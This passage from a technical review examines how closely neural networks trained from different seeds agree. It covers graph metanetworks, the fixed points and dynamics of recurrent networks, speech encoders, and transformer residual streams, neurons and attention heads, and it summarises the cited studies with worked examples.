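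By that point, the output node in the simplified network holds five numbers: its own bias, one sum for each hidden layer's biases, and one for each coordinate. If every pair of directions had a squared cosine of 10/128 and the five numbers varied equally, CKA would be about 0.76. This probably overstates the effect, because some of the directions have gone through fewer messages together and unequal variances would usually raise the score. Stacked random layers can lower agreement noticeably before training, but the initial projection contributes only a small part of the drop.

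The real ScaleGMN is nonlinear. A nonlinear function can derive several features from a single number, such as x and |x|. If the relative strength of these features depends on the seed, CKA is below 1 even for a single number. In a wide untrained layer, these differences tend to average out across units, as they do in an untrained fully connected layer. If GMNs start with high agreement and lose it later, training must be the cause.

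Training can produce much larger differences than random weights do. In the two-number example, one network could learn a cosine close to 1 and the other one close to −1. The first would then keep mostly a + b and the second mostly a − b, so CKA would approach 0. Whether this happens depends on which combinations the later layers need.

Stacked linear layers are enough to allow this freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) includes a two-layer linear network that solves its task while its hidden activations form a picture of an elephant.

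### Other differences between the networks

Yeom and Lee changed both the architecture and the kind of input. The image networks received pixels, while the GMNs received weights, which also vary for reasons unrelated to the image. Both GMNs in a pair received the same INRs, so their inputs did not differ, but the extra variation gave them more to represent, and they may have kept different parts of it.

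Papa, Valperga and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this variation in *How to Train Neural Field Representations*. They created many collections of INRs and trained a graph network to classify the INRs in each. In some collections, every INR started from the same random weights, and in others each had its own. Sharing the starting weights raised average accuracy from 37 to 72 percent on MNIST and from 19 to 27 percent on CIFAR-10. The INRs' starting weights strongly affect what a graph network can learn from them, but the experiment did not measure agreement between seeds of the graph network.

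The GMNs also trained for longer, running 30 to 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001. The image networks matched their accuracy after only 5 to 25 epochs, with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower. Short training at a low learning rate may leave a network closer to its initialization, so the cross-architecture scores might change if all the networks trained until they stopped improving. For the comparison across seeds, the longer training on MNIST removes part of this problem but makes the accuracies less equal.

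The measured layers also differed in how close they were to the class scores. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, the fourth feeds directly into the output, whereas in ScaleGMN a readout network with its own hidden layer follows the fourth message-passing step. High agreement near the output of an accurate classifier is easier to explain than high agreement further back, so part of the gap may reflect where the researchers measured. The output node is also only one of 67 nodes in an MNIST graph, and the hidden nodes' vectors might agree more or less than its own.

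Finally, no experiment removed or changed the projection while keeping everything else the same. The evidence shows that one GMN design had low CKA across seeds under these conditions, but not which part of the design was responsible.

### Experiments that could identify the cause

The check that takes the least compute would be to compare GMNs before training. Low CKA at that stage would suggest that the random layers themselves make the networks differ, while CKA that started high and fell during training would suggest that the difference comes from what the networks learned.

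A more direct test would give two GMNs the same projection weights but different random weights everywhere else. Freezing the projections would keep them identical throughout training, much as Bui and colleagues froze the input layer in their experiments with random message-passing weights. A second experiment would vary only the projections. If the projections cause most of the disagreement, sharing them should raise CKA substantially, and varying them alone should lower it almost as much as changing the whole seed does.

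Researchers could also add a projection to an image network by turning each pixel into a vector before the first ordinary layer, which would leave the dataset and the kind of input unchanged. A clear drop in agreement would support Yeom and Lee's explanation much more strongly than a comparison between images and INRs can.

To test how the number of steps affects agreement, one could train GMNs with three to eight steps on the same INRs, or keep four steps and vary the depth of the INRs. With two-layer INRs, information from the whole network would reach the output node after two steps. If the disagreement arises because this information arrives late, CKA should depend on how many steps remain after it arrives, not on the total number. The GMNs would need similar accuracy, since those with too few steps could disagree simply because they had learned less.

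Another useful variation would be to let messages travel in both directions. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that the forward ScaleGMN is the bidirectional version with the backward messages set to zero, so the two designs are easy to compare. Backward messages would give hidden nodes information about later layers, but they would not bring the first layer's weights to the output node any sooner.

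A newer design could shorten this delay. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) merges all the nodes of a layer, attention head or block into one. The resulting graph is small enough for a GMN to use attention between all nodes, so information from the first layer can reach the last in one step. Resource use also stays nearly constant as the GMN gets deeper, while ordinary GMNs run out of memory on large inputs. A comparison across seeds with and without the merging would show whether faster access to the whole network raises agreement.

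A fully connected network that reads the INR weights as a flat list could help separate the effect of the input from that of the architecture. However, its very low accuracy on the existing MNIST INRs would make the result hard to interpret, and Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, also describe this approach as performing poorly. It might become workable with INRs that all start from the same weights, because corresponding units would be more likely to keep the same place in the list. If the fully connected networks then agreed well and GMNs trained on the same INRs did not, the input could not explain the gap.

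The CIFAR-10 INRs can be used to measure how much the INRs' own seeds matter. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) introduced this dataset, which has 20 INRs for each training image, all started from different weights. One could average a GMN's vectors over the 20 INRs of each image before computing CKA between two GMNs. If the score rose sharply, the GMNs would represent the images similarly and differ mainly in how they represent variation unrelated to the images. The test images have only one INR each, so a fair test would require additional INRs for images that the GMNs had not trained on.

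Classifiers of INRs have also become more accurate. *End to End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification* (2025) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation from 38.8 to 59.6 percent, so Yeom and Lee's 35.7 percent no longer reflects what is possible. But some newer methods would complicate a comparison across seeds. In *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (2026), the classifier trains together with a network that supplies the INRs' starting weights, so each seed would produce its own INRs. Two classifiers would then receive different inputs unless the researchers kept that network the same across seeds.

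No one seems to have published any of these experiments yet. The closest recent work, *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026), trains a GMN to predict the CKA between layers of independently trained networks, using pairs of layers whose CKA has already been measured. For new networks, the GMN predicts the score from their weights and architecture, without running them on any inputs. For each layer, the GMN takes as input only the part of the network that leads up to that layer, since later weights cannot affect the representation there.

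One version turns each layer into a vector z and estimates the dissimilarity of layers u and v from the distance

d(u, v) = ‖M(z_u − z_v)‖,

where M is a learned matrix. The predictions were good enough to find corresponding layers, and to choose places where part of one network could be joined to part of another.

This GMN would be a useful contrast with ScaleGMN because its training target directly constrains the distances between the vectors Mz, whereas classification constrains only the final class scores. Two seeds that both predict CKA accurately must therefore produce similar distances between layers in Mz, even if their projection layers differ. If their earlier message-passing steps still disagreed as much as those of Yeom and Lee's GMNs, this would show that seeds can disagree in earlier steps and still end with closely matching geometry.

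## Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained from different seeds can solve the same task in qualitatively different ways, but on some tasks nearly all of them develop the same basic mechanism. Most of the evidence comes from computational neuroscience, where researchers train small recurrent networks on simple tasks and use them as models of brain circuits.

### Geometry and dynamics

Let F be the rule that turns a recurrent network's old state s and current input x into its new state s′:

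s′ = F(s, x)

Vanilla networks use the simple version of this rule described earlier. Researchers can compare the geometry of two networks by recording their states during the same trials and comparing the tables of activations, as they would for any other layer. They can also compare the networks' dynamics, meaning where F moves the state from different starting points.

A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, so that F(s, x) = s. A network with a single unit can store one bit:

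s′ = tanh(2s + 3x)

The input is usually 0, with occasional pulses of 1 or −1, and the network has to store the sign of the last pulse. When the input is 0, the network has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two are stable, so the state returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle one is unstable, so a state of 0.01 moves to 0.02, then 0.04, and eventually settles at 0.96. If the state is −0.96 when a pulse of 1 arrives, the next three states are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95, and the stored sign has changed.

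The layout of fixed points consists of their number, their stability and the paths between them. Here, an unstable point separates two stable ones. Adding a second unit that responds only to the current input would change the distances between states, but the network would still have the same three fixed points. Two networks can therefore have the same layout but different geometry.

Two networks can also have nearly the same geometry but different dynamics. Suppose one network stores a number exactly, with s′ = s, and another shrinks it slightly at each step, with s′ = 0.999s. Over a 20-step trial, the second network loses only 2 percent of the number, so the two networks' activations are almost identical. Over 1,000 steps, it loses 63 percent. Every state is a fixed point in the first network, while the second has only one fixed point, at zero. Researchers often count very slow points as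 fixed, so the layout of fixed points they report depends on how long the task lasts.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to find such points in large trained networks. They search numerically for states that minimize ‖F(s, x) − s‖² and approximate F near each one by a linear rule. Disturbances in the direction of an eigenvector of this rule shrink if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grow if it is larger than 1. In the one-unit network, the eigenvalue is 2 at the middle point and about 0.17 at the outer ones. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate, which can produce oscillations.

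### Variation across architectures

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared the geometry and dynamics of 2,880 networks per task. The networks used either a vanilla architecture or one of three gated architectures, in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step. Combining these four architectures with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights gave 96 configurations, each with 30 seeds.

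The three tasks were to store three independent bits, to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

Three independent copies of the one-unit network would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, arranged in a cube. The 8 at the corners would be stable, the 12 on the edges would have one unstable direction, the 6 on the faces would have two, and the 1 in the center would have three. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same kinds of points in a typical trained network. Eight stable points stored the eight possible combinations of bits, and points with one to three unstable directions routed the state between them.

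The geometry of the states differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions, whether measured by SVCCA or CKA. On the signal-adding task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high similarity score could therefore reflect a shared activation function more than a shared solution.

Fixed-point layouts varied far less. For the three-bit task, the researchers started the state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting transition probabilities were very similar across architectures. On the sine task, each input frequency had one fixed point, in the middle of the loop the state followed. This layout did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function. On the signal-adding task, the fixed points lay roughly along a line, which let the state hold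 a running total, but their arrangement varied with the activation function. Gated networks also spread the total over many more directions than vanilla networks did.

The clusters show that geometry tended to be more alike within an architecture than between architectures, but they don't measure how closely two seeds agreed. The layout comparison for the three-bit task required networks to have equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers left out those with an unusual number. These were less than 10 percent of the total, but they were the most likely to have a different solution.

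*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, still cites the 2019 study as evidence that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. Experiments on other tasks show that this is not a general rule.

### Different solutions from different seeds

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks: comparing the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay, comparing the lengths of two intervals, and reproducing an interval. Even networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions.

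In the pulse task, a network has to store the strength of the first pulse during the delay. One network did this with approximate fixed points, one for each strength. Another used limit cycles, closed loops that the network's state keeps following, with a different loop for each strength. Both performed well on the training trials. However, with stronger pulses and longer delays than in training, the output of the network with limit cycles began to oscillate.

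Turner and colleagues counted the solutions by reducing each network's dynamics to a small graph of where the state goes on its own and after each input. Four graphs covered 93 percent of the networks that reproduced intervals, and four others covered 88 percent of those that compared intervals. Networks trained on the pulse task varied more, and eight graphs covered only 69 percent of them. These counts include differences that training never tested, because the graphs also show what happens long after a trial ends. Two of the four main solutions for reproducing intervals were similar during the training intervals and differed only after the network had responded.

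Turner and colleagues isolated the effect of initialization in much smaller networks. They trained 10,000 networks, each with two units and four weights, to move the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle near it, and in others the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero. There were no training examples to shuffle, so only the starting weights could have caused these differences. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU, no network developed a limit cycle.

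Architecture also changed how common each solution was in the larger networks. One solution for reproducing intervals appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks but was the most common among gated recurrent units (GRUs). Other solutions appeared in all three architectures tested. Within an architecture, the seed still affects which solution a particular network reaches.

Turner and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the 2019 results because the tasks differed. The earlier tasks required an informative output at every step, while theirs required one only at the end, which leaves the networks more freedom before then. When they trained networks on the earlier signal-adding task, all of them developed an approximate line of fixed points and differed only in degree. This supports the explanation but does not prove it.

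Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* that networks can produce the same output change in nearly opposite ways. They trained 20 networks of 100 units each, from different seeds, to switch between four rhythms on cue. The output was the average activation of all units, and the training objective measured only how much of the output's power lay in the requested frequency band.

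When the output switched from the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) to the beta rhythm (14–29 Hz), the alpha oscillations of individual units faded in seven networks. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at alpha frequencies, but out of step, so their oscillations canceled in the average. In one of these networks, the units' alpha oscillations nearly doubled in strength on average, yet almost no alpha rhythm remained in the output.

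Other features were more stable across runs. Freezing the fastest tenth of the units eliminated the two fastest rhythms in the typical network, while freezing the slowest tenth left them largely intact. But how much these two rhythms relied on the same units varied, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.92. Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute the differences in mechanism to initialization, but the runs also differed in their random cue sequences and noise, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole seed rather than of initialization alone.

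Even where seeds agree on a fixed-point layout, the task may not require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained one after another, with a penalty for activity that could be predicted linearly from the earlier networks' activity. The later networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without fixed points, storing information in activity patterns that kept changing. Some performed better than the usual solutions under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. Here, as in Dong and colleagues' work on convolutional networks, ordinary training produced more agreement than the task required.

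### What makes seeds agree more

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what affects variation between seeds, which they call solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks, with 50 initializations per condition, on four tasks: storing bits, comparing delayed pulses, producing sine waves and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training at a fixed error threshold for each task, so the networks they compared had similar errors.

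To compare dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule A that predicts each network's next state from its recent states. The distance between two networks is

d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Procrustes alignment rotates one network's states to fit the other's, while DSA rotates the rule that governs how the states change. The researchers also compared recurrent weights after the best reordering of units. As a measure of behavior, they used the spread of errors across networks when the delay or the whole trial was twice as long as in training.

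The table shows how varying each of four factors affected similarity across initializations. One factor is the strength of feature learning, the extent to which training reshapes the features that the random starting weights provide.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more similar | less similar | more similar |
| Stronger feature learning | more similar | less similar | less similar |
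| More units | more similar | more similar | more similar |
| Penalty favoring sparse or low-rank weights | more similar | more similar | more similar |

The effect of harder tasks on dynamics fits a theory that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Training on harder tasks also moved the weights farther from their starting values, which may be why the final weights differed more.

Adding units made networks more similar when the strength of feature learning was held constant. In standard recurrent networks, greater width often weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics less similar. Studies that widen a network without controlling for feature learning may therefore mix two opposite effects.

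DSA distances between networks were on average about ten times those between two samples of activity from the same network, so the differences between networks were real. But the size of a DSA distance depends on the settings of the analysis, so the study is better evidence of what raises or lowers agreement than of how much agreement there is. The results for feature learning also show that networks with similar dynamics during training can behave differently later.

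The four factors had consistent effects on dynamics but not on agreement in geometry, which Huang and colleagues measured with SVCCA. A CKA or SVCCA score therefore cannot replace a comparison of dynamics. Most of the results come from vanilla networks, but a test with GRUs on the sine task confirmed the effects of difficulty on dynamics and weights.

In a later summary, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or weight penalties for finding shared mechanisms, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for modeling differences between individual animals.

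### Recurrent and convolutional speech encoders

Abdullah and Klakow (2023), in *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings*, compared how far recurrent and convolutional networks agree across initializations. Their encoders turned a recording of a spoken word into a list of 512 numbers. The recurrent encoders had three GRU layers, and the others had three convolutional layers. The researchers trained 48 encoders, using four training objectives and six initializations for each architecture. For each combination of architecture and objective, they averaged linear CKA over the 15 pairs of encoders.

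Three objectives trained the encoder together with a decoder, which had to reconstruct the recording, another recording of the same word, or the word's sequence of speech sounds. Average CKA was above 0.87 for all three in both architectures. The fourth objective was contrastive, meaning it pulled recordings of the same word together and pushed recordings of different words apart. With this objective, average CKA was only 0.61 for recurrent encoders and 0.74 for convolutional ones.

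Convolutional encoders were more consistent across seeds after training than recurrent ones, but the objective mattered more than the architecture. For recurrent encoders, CKA was at least 0.26 lower with the contrastive objective than with any other. That is twice the gap between the two architectures under the contrastive objective. Recurrent encoders distinguished words better than convolutional ones under every objective, and contrastive training gave the best performance, so poor learning does not explain the low CKA scores.

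Before training, CKA was about 0.98 for both architectures, and the untrained encoders' outputs varied along very few directions. Abdullah and Klakow argue that this lack of variation cannot explain their consistency scores, because CKA compares patterns of similarity between inputs. However, if the same property of the recordings, such as their length, dominated the output of every untrained encoder, CKA would be close to 1, as it is for fully over-smoothed GCNs. Some of the drop during training may therefore come from encoders using more directions, which gives them more ways to differ.

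*FlowGenesis* (2026) describes a recurrent network that changes its number of units during training. On Fashion-MNIST, the geometry of its representations was similar across seeds (CKA of 0.87 to 0.91), but its recurrent weights were much less similar (0.41 to 0.45 after matching units).

The gap between the recurrent and convolutional speech encoders may have a cause other than recurrence. The convolutional encoders averaged their features over time before producing the output vector, which could have removed some differences between initializations. Abdullah and Klakow also compared only the final outputs, so two recurrent encoders with a high CKA could still have processed the sound with different dynamics.

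## Transformers for images and text

Transformers trained from different seeds can arrange their inputs in much the same geometry yet share few individual neurons. Attention heads with the same function often appear in every run, but not always in the same layer. The geometry agrees more than the neurons do partly because transformer blocks pass information to one another through a space with almost no fixed axes.

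### Why the residual stream can rotate

The residual stream is the running total to which each attention or feedforward block adds its result. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, a feedforward block computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the token's vector after normalization, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. An attention head also begins by multiplying x by weight matrices and ends by multiplying its result by another matrix. Neither kind of block applies a nonlinear function to the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time.

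Let Q be a rotation. Multiply everything that adds to the stream by Q, including the vectors that represent the input tokens, and multiply every matrix that takes input from the stream by Qᵀ, which reverses the rotation. The hidden units of a feedforward block then receive

(W_in Qᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x,

as before, and the block's output is the old output rotated by Q. The final layer reverses the rotation in the same way. All the numbers in the residual stream have changed, but the predictions have not. For example, a unit with input weights (2, 1) computes 2 from the vector (1, 0). After a rotation of 45°, the weights are (0.71, 2.12), the vector is (0.71, 0.71), and the result is still 2.

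Normalization slightly restricts this freedom. Before each block, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Both steps commute with any rotation that fixes the direction in which all entries are equal, and the learned scale of each coordinate can be folded into the next weight matrix. A stream with 768 coordinates can therefore still be rotated freely within the other 767 dimensions.

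The hidden units of a feedforward block can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but mixing them by rotation does change it. For example, GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (0.84, −0.16). Rotating the values by 45°, applying GELU and rotating back gives (0.92, −0.92) instead.

Attention heads in the same layer can also swap positions between seeds. A head's attention weights over the tokens stay the same when the residual stream rotates, so researchers can compare them directly after matching the heads.

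Trained networks may still share axes in the residual stream. Adam, a common optimizer for transformers, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so training could favor some axes over others. Settling the question requires comparing trained networks.

### Vision transformers

Kapoor and colleagues trained copies of ViT-B/16 from different seeds and compared them using the same three measures as in their study of convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each image and layer, they used the vector of the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches through attention.

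Agreement fell with depth under all three measures, as it had in convolutional networks. Procrustes alignment scored about as high as linear regression, so a rotation aligned the representations from different seeds almost as well as any linear map could.

In the test for shared axes, randomly rotating one of the two vision transformers did not change the permutation score by a statistically significant amount. Coordinates in one network matched coordinates in the other no better than they matched random directions. In convolutional networks, the same kind of rotation had lowered the score in nearly every layer.

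Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the activation function explains this. Their argument that only a reordering keeps all activations non-negative applies to ReLU but not to GELU, which can output small negative values. They also point out that the penultimate layer often has no nonlinearity.

The choice of vector may explain this better. The class token's vector belongs to the residual stream, which can rotate almost freely whichever activation function the feedforward blocks use. A standard ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then applies ReLU to that total, which ties it to particular axes.

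The result therefore shows that these networks share no axes in the class token's part of the residual stream. Kapoor and colleagues did not compare the hidden units inside the feedforward blocks, so it is unknown whether those match. The patch tokens, which carry information about particular parts of the image, could agree more or less than the class token does. The vision transformers trained on ImageNet for 25 epochs and the convolutional networks for 80, so a difference between their scores may not come from the architecture.

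### Sentence vectors in Pythia

For text, Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160m trained from different seeds. Pythia-160m is a language model with about 160 million parameters. Each row of their tables held the vector for one sentence from the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning.

Procrustes alignment and linear regression gave nearly identical scores, while permutation alignment scored lower. Agreement stayed high across the layers. Each layer agreed most with layers at a similar depth, even when the second model was Pythia-70m, which has fewer layers.

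Kapoor and colleagues do not specify how they produced each sentence's vector from its token vectors. If they averaged the tokens, the averaging could have raised agreement. For example, half the variance of each token vector might describe the whole sentence and be the same in both models, while the other half is specific to the token and unrelated between models. Comparing single tokens would then give a correlation of 0.5, but averaging ten tokens would reduce the unrelated variance to a tenth and raise the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. If they used the last token's vector instead, the result applies only to the ends of sentences.

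The scores are therefore good evidence that the models arrange whole sentences similarly, but weaker evidence that they represent the words within a sentence similarly. Kapoor and colleagues do not report a random-rotation test for Pythia. The low permutation scores alone cannot show whether its residual stream has shared axes, because imperfect matches would lower the scores whether or not the axes are shared.

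### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. BERT is an older language model that uses the text on both sides of each word. The researchers averaged each sentence's token vectors within a layer, so the caution about averaging also applies here.

They allowed a much more flexible alignment than a rotation. They fitted an invertible neural network, which can bend the space of one model to fit the other as long as every step is reversible. Each step splits a vector into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

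b′ = b ⊙ exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where s and t are learned functions and ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since a is still there afterwards, one can compute s(a) and t(a) again and recover b.

In a trial on artificial data, this method recovered a known nonlinear distortion almost exactly. The remaining distance was 0.006, compared with 0.31 for CCA and 1.09 for linear regression. However, the distortion came from a random network of the same kind the researchers fitted, which favored their method.

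Across the BERT models, shallow layers generally agreed more than deep ones, which suggests that the lower agreement of deep layers is not just a result of using linear measures. But an invertible map is a looser standard than any of Kapoor and colleagues' three measures. It can stretch some distances and shrink others, so a good fit shows that two models hold similar information about sentences but doesn't show that they have the same geometry.

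### The PolyPythias runs

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found that the models' task performance, intermediate representations and parameter changes during training were all largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The researchers studied the representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover linguistic features from a model's activations. If a probe works equally well in two models, both contain the feature in an accessible form. The models may still arrange their inputs differently or spread the feature over different neurons, so these results are evidence of shared information but not of shared geometry or matching neurons.

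The standard PolyPythias runs differ in both initialization and training data order. EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, also provides Pythia-160m runs that differ only in initialization. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the disagreement between runs comes from the starting weights alone.

### Neurons that recur

Single neurons agree far less than sentence vectors do. For every feedforward neuron in one GPT-2 model, Gurnee and colleagues searched each of four other seeds for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves. The difference between the two results, averaged over the four other models, is the excess correlation:

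excess = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this standard, 4.2 percent of neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, compared with about 1.3 percent in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160m.

The share depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no principled way to choose one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that three quarters of the way through training GPT-2 small, 11.3 percent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 percent passed 0.5, and 2.4 percent passed 0.6. The 5.7 percent figure is not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.2 percent, because the later study compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four, and used only 5 million tokens.

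The comparison with random mixtures also tests whether the networks share axes. An excess of 0.5 means that a neuron has a much better counterpart among the other model's actual neurons than among random directions in the same layer. A small share of GPT-2's neurons pass this test, so the model's GELU activation alone does not prevent networks from sharing axes. Together with the vision transformer result, this fits the symmetry argument, because shared axes appeared where a nonlinear function acts on each unit and not in the residual stream. But the two results come from different models and kinds of data, so a stronger test would compare the residual stream and the feedforward neurons of the same networks.

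Many universal neurons have simple roles. Some respond to one word or to the previous word, some to a token's position in the text, and others to a subject such as medicine. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, each responding mainly to one letter.

Universal neurons also differ from other neurons in the same model. They usually have large weights and a strongly negative bias, and they activate rarely but can do so very strongly. A researcher with only one trained model can therefore make an informed guess about which neurons are likely to recur across seeds.

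It is less certain how much a model relies on its universal neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, switching off all the other neurons hardly changed the predictions. If that is right, about 94 percent of the feedforward neurons in these models are nearly dispensable, a surprising result that needs replication. Switching off the universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for individual words are concentrated in the first two layers, so the result may mostly reflect how the models process single words.

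### Matching attention heads

Bali and colleagues studied attention heads in 26 configurations of GPT-like models with 2 to 12 layers. They trained 50 copies of each smaller model and five of each 12-layer model. For a given prompt, a head's attention is a table with one row per token, and each row gives the proportions in which that token draws on itself and earlier tokens. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head, they kept the best match in the same layer of another copy of the model.

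Agreement was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle and higher again toward the end. The dip was larger in models with more layers. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, but for heads in the middle it was more often in a neighboring layer.

Agreement fell sharply as the researchers increased the length of the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions among tokens in longer prompts, but the measure itself may be partly responsible, because short prompts can make very different heads look somewhat alike. For example, one head might always attend to the preceding token and another to the first token of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, and for the second token, the preceding token is also the first. The two heads' attention tables are therefore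 identical in the first two rows and don't overlap in any other row. Their cosine similarity is 2/n for n tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

Redundancy may also raise the scores. Heads within the same layer resembled one another more in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. A head in a layer full of near-duplicates is easy to match because another run has many similar candidates.

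Agreement between heads also depended on the optimizer. AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately, improved it in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and usually left their ability to predict text almost unchanged. Two groups that train equally good models with different optimizers could therefore find different degrees of agreement.

Bali and colleagues conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth. They measured a head's importance by how much the predictions worsened when they removed it. However, the correlations within layers were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence.

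It is also unclear whether heads agree more or less than the residual stream does. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, whereas Ren and colleagues found that BERT's attention weights agreed more than its representations did. These results may not conflict, since the studies used different kinds of model and different methods. Bali and colleagues also measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity. These measures are not on the same scale, so a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily mean greater agreement than a cosine similarity of 0.7.

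### Heads with a particular function

When researchers find an attention head with a particular function, they usually want to know only whether other runs have one too. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb," the adjective shows whether the lamb is meat or an animal.

In the main version of Pythia-14m, two heads in the third layer attended strongly to such adjectives. Disabling them reduced the match between the model's representations and human judgments of meaning more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. Rivière and Trott also searched nine more runs with different seeds. The head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in the third layer in about half of these runs and in the fourth in the others, so its depth was similar across seeds but not fixed.

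Heads with the same attention pattern in different seeds may not have the same function. When Rivière and Trott separated the adjective from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb," one of the two heads in the main version attended mostly to the word just before the noun. Its attention depended largely on position, although it had seemed to pick out informative adjectives. A head in another seed could show the same pattern and do little to help with meaning. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main versions of the models, so the role of the matching heads in the other seeds is untested.

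### Coarse organization

A model's overall organization can recur across seeds even when different heads fill the same roles. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a very small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward blocks. They slightly disturbed each head's weights to estimate whether the head helps make each token, in its context, more or less likely. If the disturbances that harm the model's predictions overall also make a token less likely, the head normally supports that token.

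This gives 16 numbers per token, one for each head. The researchers then drew a two-dimensional map on which tokens with similar numbers lie close together. Different heads performed induction in different seeds, continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. But the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces, tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four seeds.

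Much of this resemblance could come from a single property, which is whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. In the most closely studied seed, the direction that reflects this property accounted for 95 percent of the variance. Maps could share this feature even if the networks divided the work very differently. The second direction is more informative because it separated the induction heads from the other heads in their layer in all four seeds.

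Gurnee and colleagues found a similar regularity in larger models that do have feedforward blocks. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of next tokens, such as years, became more common from about the middle of the network onward. In the final layers, the balance shifted suddenly toward neurons that make such groups less likely. The number and depth of neurons with a given role can therefore recur across seeds even though only about 1 percent of individual neurons do.

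### What carries over to another run

Trott distinguishes five ways a finding about one model can hold for another. The second model may have a part with the same function, and that part may develop at the same point in training, lie at a similar depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to a similar region of the space of weights or activations. Induction heads meet the first four criteria, according to the research Trott reviews. They also directly help predict the next token, so training favors them in every run.

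Findings about geometry, such as that a layer places sentences with similar meanings close together, are the most likely to hold across seeds. In vision transformers and BERT, they are more reliable for early layers than for deep ones. For language models, the evidence is mainly about whole sentences.

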